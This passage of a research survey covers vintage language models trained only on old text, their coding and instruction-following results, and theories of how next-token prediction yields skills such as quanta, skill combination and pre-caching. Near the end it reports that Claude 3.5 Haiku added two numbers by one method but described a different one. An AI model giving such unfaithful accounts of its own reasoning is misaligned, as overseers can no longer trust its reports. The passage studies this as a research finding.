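The gap nearly closed after a great deal of training aimed at programming. In *talkie-1930-coder*, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the developer ricdomolm reports that the 1930 model fixed 4.48 per cent of tasks in a version of SWE-bench after further training on 100,000 records of AI agents working on software problems. The tasks require a model to fix real faults in existing Python projects, and the result covers five runs of 446 tasks each.

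The twin, ricdomolm's *talkie-web-coder*, went through the same training and fixed 5.75 per cent over three runs. The 1930 model fixed between 16 and 23 faults per run, while the twin fixed 31 in one run and 23 in each of the other two. The twin is probably a bit better, but its advantage is surprisingly small for a model that had read modern web pages, including some code.

OpenAI was similarly surprised in 2021, when starting Codex from a language model instead of random parameters did not improve its final score. With enough examples of the task, a model's earlier training text seems to matter less. However, both of talkie's scores are very low. The models may have fixed only the easiest faults, and differences in earlier training text could matter more on harder ones. Neither score is evidence of an untrained ability, because the models were trained directly to repair software.

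### Instructions from etiquette manuals

Vintage models also allow a stricter test of instruction following, because text from 1930 contains no conversations with chatbots.

Levine and colleagues made their first tuning data from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides. A cookbook, for instance, easily provides a request for a recipe and a good response. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's replies to a variety of new prompts, and trained talkie towards the replies it judged better. On prompts reserved for testing, Claude's average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they tuned talkie again on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

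The finished chat model therefore doesn't reflect only 1930-era text. After training with Claude, an earlier version with 7 billion parameters wrote in numbered lists like those in modern web articles. The fairly poor rating of 2.0 is a better guide to what the model had learned from the old manuals. But that rating came from a single model, which may have scored talkie lower for sounding old-fashioned.

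In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tried harder to keep modern language out. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost all from books in Harvard's library. They then tuned it on 1,000 examples, the same number as in LIMA. Every response came from a passage in an old document and could use only words from that passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". A program rejected any response that broke this rule. In another version they added 30 conversations, half from sources such as catechisms and Dickens and half from debates in the British Parliament.

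The tuned model reportedly did about as well as other vintage models whose makers had relied more on modern AI. A base model therefore probably doesn't need chatbot transcripts to learn to follow instructions. Training on old books and then on a thousand examples is enough to teach some version of the skill.

A modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the instructions to go with the old responses, and people checked them. Luo and colleagues reduced modern AI's role in a larger data set by training TypewriterLM on the first 1,000 examples to write instructions itself. It wrote instructions for many more old passages, and 287,860 pairs remained after a language model filtered out the bad ones. Tuning on the responses alone, which worked for Llama 2 and OLMo, would require no instructions.

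TypewriterLM's basic abilities are limited, so it is unlikely to make a good assistant. Before tuning, it scored 43.3 per cent on easy school science questions, compared with 55.8 for talkie and 50.8 for the largest GPT-2. Qwen3-4B, a modern base model with 4 billion parameters, scored 77.4. Some of these questions would have been hard for anyone in 1913.

### Later text that slips in

All of this depends on keeping modern text out of the training data, which is difficult. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, the 7-billion-parameter version of talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of the laws he had signed. The larger version has learned about the United Nations and the division of Germany.

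Modern text can get into the training data because a library has recorded the wrong date for a book, or because an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues used a program to look for words and phrases that were too recent, but it missed some. Newer scanning software uses language models to read difficult pages, and these sometimes insert modern facts that are not on the page. Another vintage model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still writes "Digitized by Google".

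Luo and colleagues removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notes from their text. They then tested for leaks with descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, using a measure of how unexpected a model finds each description:

bits per byte = total loss on the description / (ln 2 × its length in bytes)

Dividing surprisal by text length in bytes makes models comparable even if they split text into tokens differently. Vintage models had higher surprisal for events after their cutoff dates, while the modern Llama 3.1 had about the same surprisal for events from all periods. Levine and colleagues had seen the same increase for talkie, with the sharpest rise for events in the 1950s and 1960s.

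These tests show that the models lack most knowledge of the modern world, but they can't rule out small leaks, because a few modern pages would hardly affect an average over thousands of events. Such leaks are a serious problem when testing whether a model could have predicted the war, since a single footnote could easily teach it a fact about the war. They matter much less for programming, because a model would need far more than a footnote to learn Python, and talkie's very simple programs don't suggest that it had read much code.

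### Newer vintage models

Vintage models have become a small field. *Making a vintage LLM from scratch* (Constantin, 2026) describes a hobby project that produced a model with 340 million parameters and a cutoff of 1900 for about $80. In October, *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduced models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. It checks the training text and the finished models for leaks in the same way, so the results can be compared directly. It also compares one of its models with a modern Polish model of nearly the same size, which rules out size as the reason for any difference. In *BodleianLLM*, Oxford's Bodleian Libraries announced a model based on the university's digitised collections. The model is due to be finished in 2027, and its cutoff date has not been set.

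*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that suits these models better than modern exams do. Its 866 questions cover the period from 1831 to 1930, and nearly all the answers come from documents of the time. Judged by the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers, talkie's base model chose correctly on 44.0 per cent of the questions about knowledge and inference, compared with 34.1 per cent for its web-trained twin and 25.1 per cent for talkie's chat version. The chat tuning may have damaged what talkie knew, or only made probabilities a worse measure of it. When models had to write their own answers, the vintage ones could not match commercial assistants.

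A much larger vintage model would show whether the slow improvement in programming continues. Levine and colleagues said in April 2026 that they were training one at the level of GPT-3. They also estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, which they expect to be enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

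## 2023–2026: Theories of how predicting text produces general skills

Studies of training data can show which pages teach a skill, but they can't show why learning to predict those pages produces a skill that works on new problems. The usual answer is that some tokens are very hard to predict without doing the task that produced them. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, give the example of predicting what follows "2534 + 7261 =". There are too many possible sums to memorise, so a model that reliably predicts the answers must be able to add.

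This argument assumes a model that already predicts well, and doesn't show that training will produce one. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model that can't add has an extra loss of 5 on each of those tokens. Learning to add would lower its average loss by only 0.00005, and training may produce easier improvements instead.

Two models can reach the same loss with different skills. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained small models briefly on artificial data, then on about 100 billion tokens of web text. The artificial data was steps of formal logic for one model and matching brackets for another. Both ended with an average loss of about 2.40 per token, but on 17 simple language tasks the logic model averaged 87.4 per cent and the bracket model 80.3 per cent. A useful theory therefore has to predict which skills a model gains as its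 loss falls, not just that it gains some.

### Skills as separate units

Michaud and colleagues suggest that what a model learns comes in indivisible units, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a method such as continuing a sequence of numbers. At any moment the model either has a given quantum or doesn't, and it learns the most frequently used ones first. They assume that the frequencies follow a power law:

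p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here p_k is the share of tokens that need the kth most common quantum, α sets how quickly the shares shrink, and ζ(α+1) is the number that makes them add up to 1. In the simplest version, each token needs one quantum, and the loss on that token is b before the model learns the quantum and a afterwards. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of

L_n = a + (b − a) × (p_{n+1} + p_{n+2} + …) ≈ a + (b − a) / (α ζ(α+1)) × n^−α

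With α = 1, b = 3 and a = 1, the most common quantum matters for 61 per cent of tokens, the second for 15 per cent and the tenth for 0.6 per cent. The average loss is 1.12 once the model has learned ten quanta, 1.012 after a hundred and 1.0012 after a thousand. The model learns each quantum all at once, but learning the hundredth lowers the average loss by only about 0.0001, so the overall loss curve looks smooth.

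If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, the loss also falls as a power of model size, as it does in practice. Real models improve much more slowly than in this example. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for six of the Pythia models, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten removes only about 17 per cent of the avoidable loss.

To test the idea, researchers trained networks on artificial data made up of 500 small tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. The networks learned each task suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the assumed structure into the data.

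The evidence from real text is weaker. Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and grouped together tokens whose predictions would improve with similar changes to the model's parameters. Many groups corresponded to a recognisable skill. According to the theory, group sizes should shrink as a power law with an exponent of 1.08. The measured exponent was 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so the agreement is only weak evidence for the theory.

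On most tokens, the loss fell at several model sizes, not just one. Michaud and colleagues suggest that these tokens need several quanta, but acknowledge that a gradual process might be a simpler explanation. Loss curves alone can't refute the theory if a sudden drop counts as one quantum and a gradual decline counts as many.

The later study by Wang and colleagues supports part of this theory. In it, the loss on individual tokens fell in short drops that added up to a smooth overall curve. The times at which tokens were learned followed a power law, and the researchers found the same pattern when they varied the amount of text or the size of the model instead of the length of training. But tokens learned at the same time may not depend on the same computation.

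The theory also predicts that loss falls a little more slowly with training steps than with parameters. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that this usually underestimates the benefit of more steps, and proposes an alternative "Domino" model in which the exponents for steps and parameters are equal. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) nevertheless uses the idea of quanta to explain why larger models gain less when text is scarce. On this account, training again on the same text gives a model no examples of new rare skills.

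Michaud and colleagues treated quanta as independent, although they suspected that some depend on others. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add such dependencies. Their example is calculating x⁸, which is much easier for a network that can already square a number, since it only has to square three times. They derive an approximate rule:

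time to learn a skill ∝ difficulty, given what the model already knows / share of examples that need the skill

In one experiment, networks were trained on basic artificial tasks and on composite tasks that built on them. When the composite tasks were 1.1 times as frequent as the basic ones, the networks learned the basic tasks first. When the composite tasks were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of the composite tasks first, apparently by a direct route that did not use the basic ones. The tasks were the same in both cases, so whether a network builds on basic tasks depends partly on how often each task occurs in its data.

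### Why falling loss should bring combinations of skills

Understanding an ordinary sentence often requires several skills at once. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, discuss a well-known example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Working out who feared violence requires interpreting the pronoun "they", understanding "because" and knowing something about councils and demonstrations. A model that assigns equal probability to the councilmen and the demonstrators has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, on a question that a person would answer with certainty.

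Their theory makes three main assumptions:

- Each piece of text requires k skills, drawn at random from a long list.
- A model's mistakes on simple multiple-choice questions about a text closely track its excess loss, meaning the loss that remains after subtracting the unavoidable unpredictability of language.
- Loss falls with scale as it did in earlier experiments. With N parameters and D training tokens, one published formula is L = 1.61 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28, where 1.61 is the unavoidable part.

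Under this formula, using ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text roughly halves the excess loss. Arora and Goyal prove that the level of performance the theory guaranteed on single skills before the halving is guaranteed on pairs of skills after it, and on groups of four after another halving.

The proof works by joining texts in pairs. Suppose a model fails on 10 per cent of texts and a larger one fails on 5 per cent. The larger model then fails on at most 10 per cent of the joined texts. If each original text needs k random skills, each joined text needs 2k, or k random pairs, so the calculation that applied to single skills and single texts now applies to pairs. The random mixing is essential because it prevents a small set of failed texts from containing most of the examples of many skills.

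With 10,000 skills there are 10³² ways to fill eight places, far more than a training text of 10¹³ tokens could contain. A model that is good at most groups of eight skills must therefore be able to handle combinations that were not in its training text.

Arora and Goyal's result follows mostly from their assumption that loss keeps falling on new text. If new text is full of new combinations of skills, a model can't keep getting better at predicting it without getting better at new combinations. Arora and Goyal deliberately leave out how training achieves this. Their guarantee also covers only text like the training text, and it applies to most combinations, not to any particular one.

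The assumption that skills mix at random is also doubtful, since legal vocabulary tends to appear with legal reasoning and rarely with recipes. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes instead that a model can combine two skills only if it has learned the prerequisites of both and has seen them together often enough. Unusual combinations would then take longer to learn than common ones.

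### A metaphor, a fallacy and a duel

Yu, Kaur and colleagues, including Arora and Goyal, designed a test of unusual skill combinations in *Skill-Mix* (2023). They listed 101 language skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. A program picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model has to show all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences about the topic. When asked to combine four skills in a text about duelling, GPT-4 wrote that victory in "this dance with steel" was as certain as an object's fall to the ground, which uses two of the skills, metaphor and everyday physics. It wrote four sentences instead of the allowed three, but corrected this when asked to check its answer.

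The table shows the percentage of combinations for which at least one of three attempts got full marks, with GPT-4 as the grader. The stricter version left out 17 common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the text mentioned it by name.

| Model | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 94 | 68 | 52 | 36 | 29 |
| GPT-4, stricter version | 95 | 66 | 48 | 12 | 8 |
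| GPT-3.5 | 53 | 20 | 8 | 4 | – |
| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | 28 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 22 | 5 | 2 | – | – |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 5 | 0 | 0 | – | – |

To estimate how many of the combinations GPT-4 could have read, Yu and colleagues used a public collection of web text. They calculated

largest share of combinations in the training text = p_s^k × p_t × L

where p_s is the average share of sentences that show a given skill (at most 0.0144), p_t is the share on a given topic (at most 0.0022) and L is the number of sentences (at most 50 billion). For five skills this gives about 7 per cent. GPT-4 succeeded on 12 per cent in the stricter version, so at least 5 of those 12 points must come from new combinations. For six skills the limit is 0.1 per cent, compared with a success rate of 8 per cent.

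The result for five skills is fragile. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's training text, and if that text were twice as long as the public collection, the limit would rise to 14 per cent and the argument would fail. The result for six skills has a much larger margin, but the formula assumes that skills occur independently, which the researchers checked only for pairs. GPT-4 also graded its own work. The researchers spot-checked its grades and found that human graders disagreed considerably with each other.

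Skill-Mix is good evidence that GPT-4 could combine skills in new ways, but it hardly tests the predicted rate of improvement. All the models had been instruction-tuned, so their scores don't show what they had learned from prediction alone. The Llama 2 models improved with size, but they shared a training set, so only the number of parameters changed. A proper test would train base models at several scales, with more text as well as more parameters, and check whether each halving of the excess loss brings competence on pairs of skills up to the previous level for single skills.

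### A similar order in different models

If models learn common skills first and build others from them, different models should learn skills in a similar order. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* with 53 simple tasks and 38 composite ones. A simple task might be turning "run" into "running", and a composite one turning it into "RUNNING". They used base models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, and tested about 20 copies of each model saved during training. They counted a task as learned when a model first reached 80 per cent accuracy on it.

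The models learned the tasks in a similar order across all 45 pairs of models, with rank correlations from 0.64 to 0.93, averaging 0.81. Copying and simple questions about whom a pronoun refers to came early, followed by capitalizing letters, then word forms, then translation. The models had different training data, so the order doesn't depend on one company's choice of web pages. However, the agreement dropped substantially when the researchers defined learning as reaching a fixed fraction of each model's own best score. They also tied all the tasks a model never learned for last place, which probably raised the correlations a little.

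In 54 of 76 cases, models reached 80 per cent on a composite task no earlier than on either of its parts. In 19 cases they did so before reaching it on one part, and in three before reaching it on either. The 54 cases are weaker evidence than they seem that models build on earlier skills. To write "RUNNING", a model has to get both the word form and the capitals right, so we would expect it to reach 80 per cent later even if it learned the whole task separately. The other 22 cases suggest that a model can sometimes use a skill inside a larger task before it can use that skill on request.

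Liu and colleagues also predicted how models would learn a composite task without using their scores on it. They recorded the network's internal activity on each task and estimated the missing learning curve from tasks with similar activity. The estimates explained 68 to 84 per cent of the variation on average, depending on the model. When they used only simple tasks for comparison, the average error rose for every model. Composite tasks therefore seem to share something that their parts lack, perhaps the need for a general ability to apply one operation to the result of another.

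### How small models lose rare skills

In the quantization model, a larger network learns more because it has room for more quanta. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, found that lack of room also makes a small network forget. They began with artificial tasks for which they could prove what a network of a given width would keep. Each task has several features, and the network ranks them by

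utility = how often the task occurs × how much the feature helps with it

Suppose a common task makes up 92 per cent of the data and a rare one 8 per cent, and that in both tasks the features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Multiplying each strength by the task's share of the data gives the common task's features utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.06, and the rare task's best feature a utility of 0.08. A network with room for three features uses all of them for the common task, while a network with room for four also learns the main feature of the rare one. The smaller network could represent the rare task well, but training does not favour this in the long run.

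The small network learned a little from each example of the rare task, but updates from the common tasks overwrote that learning before the next example arrived. A larger network soon learned all the features needed for the common tasks. Updates from those tasks then became weak, so the small gains on the rare task could accumulate.

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text, and inserted two invented tasks at controlled frequencies. In one, the model had to compare two of 100 random tokens according to a hidden order. Only the larger models learned the tasks when examples were rare, and they also got new examples right, so they hadn't just memorised the training examples. One example in every batch of text worked better than 100 examples in every hundredth batch, although the total was the same.

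Finally, the researchers compared the updates from ordinary text with the change that the comparison task needed. In the model with 20 million parameters, the overlap between the two varied erratically from batch to batch. In the model with 1 billion parameters, the two were almost unrelated, so ordinary text barely disturbed what the model had learned about the task. Huang and colleagues don't claim that this is the only advantage of size, but their result implies that including more examples of a rare task could sometimes replace a larger model, as deliberately adding code did for small Codex models.

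### Features that don't help with the next token

A model trained to predict the next token can compute more than that token requires. Its attention heads can bring in information from earlier positions, so training also rewards storing information that will be useful later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this pre-caching. They also describe circuit sharing, in which a feature learned because it helps at some positions also appears at others where it doesn't, since the network uses the same parameters at every position.

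In one artificial task, the first half of each text was random, and the second half consisted of the tokens that had most often followed "A" in the first half. Tracking which tokens follow "A" does not help a model predict the next token in the first half, but the model needs that information to predict the second half. Rofin and colleagues trained some models with the pre-caching signal blocked, so that the loss on a later token could not change what the network computed at earlier positions. Models trained this way never learned the task.

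The same effects appeared in a network that predicted legal moves in the board game Othello. Its representation of the board was most accurate for the squares that affected the next legal moves, but it was also better than chance for the others.

In language experiments with short children's stories, blocking pre-caching raised the average loss from 2.53 to 3.29, so the typical probability of the right token fell from about 8 per cent to under 4. The models still represented parts of speech and simple grammar about as well. In Google's Gemma 2, a much larger model, the features with unusually large effects on later tokens often concerned code or the formal structure of a text. This makes sense because a program may use a variable many lines after defining it.

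Pre-caching is not necessarily planning. Rofin and colleagues also trained a simple predictor to use Gemma's internal activity to predict tokens several positions ahead, and the features with the most pre-caching contributed less to its predictions than the other features did.

### A new instruction

According to the quantization model, a base model should be able to follow the request "Summarise this letter in two sentences, without mentioning the rent" if it has learned to summarise, count sentences, avoid a topic and connect requests with responses. If researchers made pages with requests and responses much more common in the training text and models did not learn to connect them any sooner, that would be evidence against the quantization model. Arora and Goyal's theory predicts that larger models can meet more conditions at once, even in new combinations. If loss kept falling but models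 improved only on familiar combinations, at least one of the theory's assumptions would be wrong.

Existing results don't settle the question. Assistants perform worse as the number of conditions rises, but those tests used tuned models and often counted a reply as a success only if it met every condition.

Neither theory explains why a base model may reply to this request with another request. Both are about how well a model predicts text, and another request can be a good prediction. The Bayesian account of prompting comes closer, since it treats the prompt as evidence about what kind of document the prompt belongs to. Rofin's results explain how a model could store the condition about rent until it is needed, but not why the model would follow it.

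### A new program

The quantization model predicts fairly clearly that a language model can't learn programming skills that its training text never requires. Talkie, which was trained on pre-1931 text, fits this prediction well, since all its correct programs were one-liners or small changes to code in the prompt. If a larger vintage model with no leaked code in its training text wrote programs using Python features absent from both that text and the prompt, the theory would need a very different explanation of where skills come from.

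Arora and Goyal's theory suggests that a model which knows many programming operations should also learn to combine them in new ways as it grows. Codex's performance fell steeply with each added string operation, which seems to count against this idea, but the result came from one scale and so doesn't measure how quickly combinations improve. Loss may also fall more slowly on code than on other text, and the theory can't predict the rate for a particular subject. A fair test would remove chosen pairs of operations from the training programs, keep each operation common on its own, and check whether larger models could still combine them.

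Under Minniti's rule, a model may also learn a very common piece of code, such as a loop that reads a file line by line, before it can use the parts separately. If Huang's account is right, small models should be worst at rarely used programming languages, and spacing the examples more evenly should help. If spacing made no difference for real languages, forgetting would be a poor explanation for the gap between small and large models.

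### An explanation of an answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but described another. This fits the quantization model, in which doing addition and explaining it can be separate quanta, or units of skill. In Arora and Goyal's theory, a plausible explanation is a combination of skills, such as arithmetic, reasoning about cause and effect, and adopting a teacher's tone. Both theories suggest that larger models will give better explanations, but neither gives a reason to expect those explanations to describe the method the model used.

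Pre-caching makes faithful explanations possible but unlikely. A network can keep information that has no immediate use, but a record of its own calculation would rarely help it predict other people's writing. Researchers could challenge this view by changing a base model's internal method and showing that its explanations change to match, without special training. In the closest existing test, Lindsey's base models detected planted concepts no better than chance, which supports the view.

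### The missing list of skills

All these predictions depend on knowing what counts as one skill. Michaud and colleagues look for quanta after training, while Arora and Goyal's proof does not require a list of skills. Liu and colleagues chose their tasks by hand and did not claim that a network divides its work the same way. If a model fails at a new program, a defender of either theory can always say that the program needed another skill the model had not yet learned.

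*Exact theory of next-token prediction* (November 2026) derives formulas for the test error of an idealised network with attention, but a formula for the average error doesn't identify the skills behind it. The paper's introduction still calls the mechanics of next-token prediction "obscure and mysterious".
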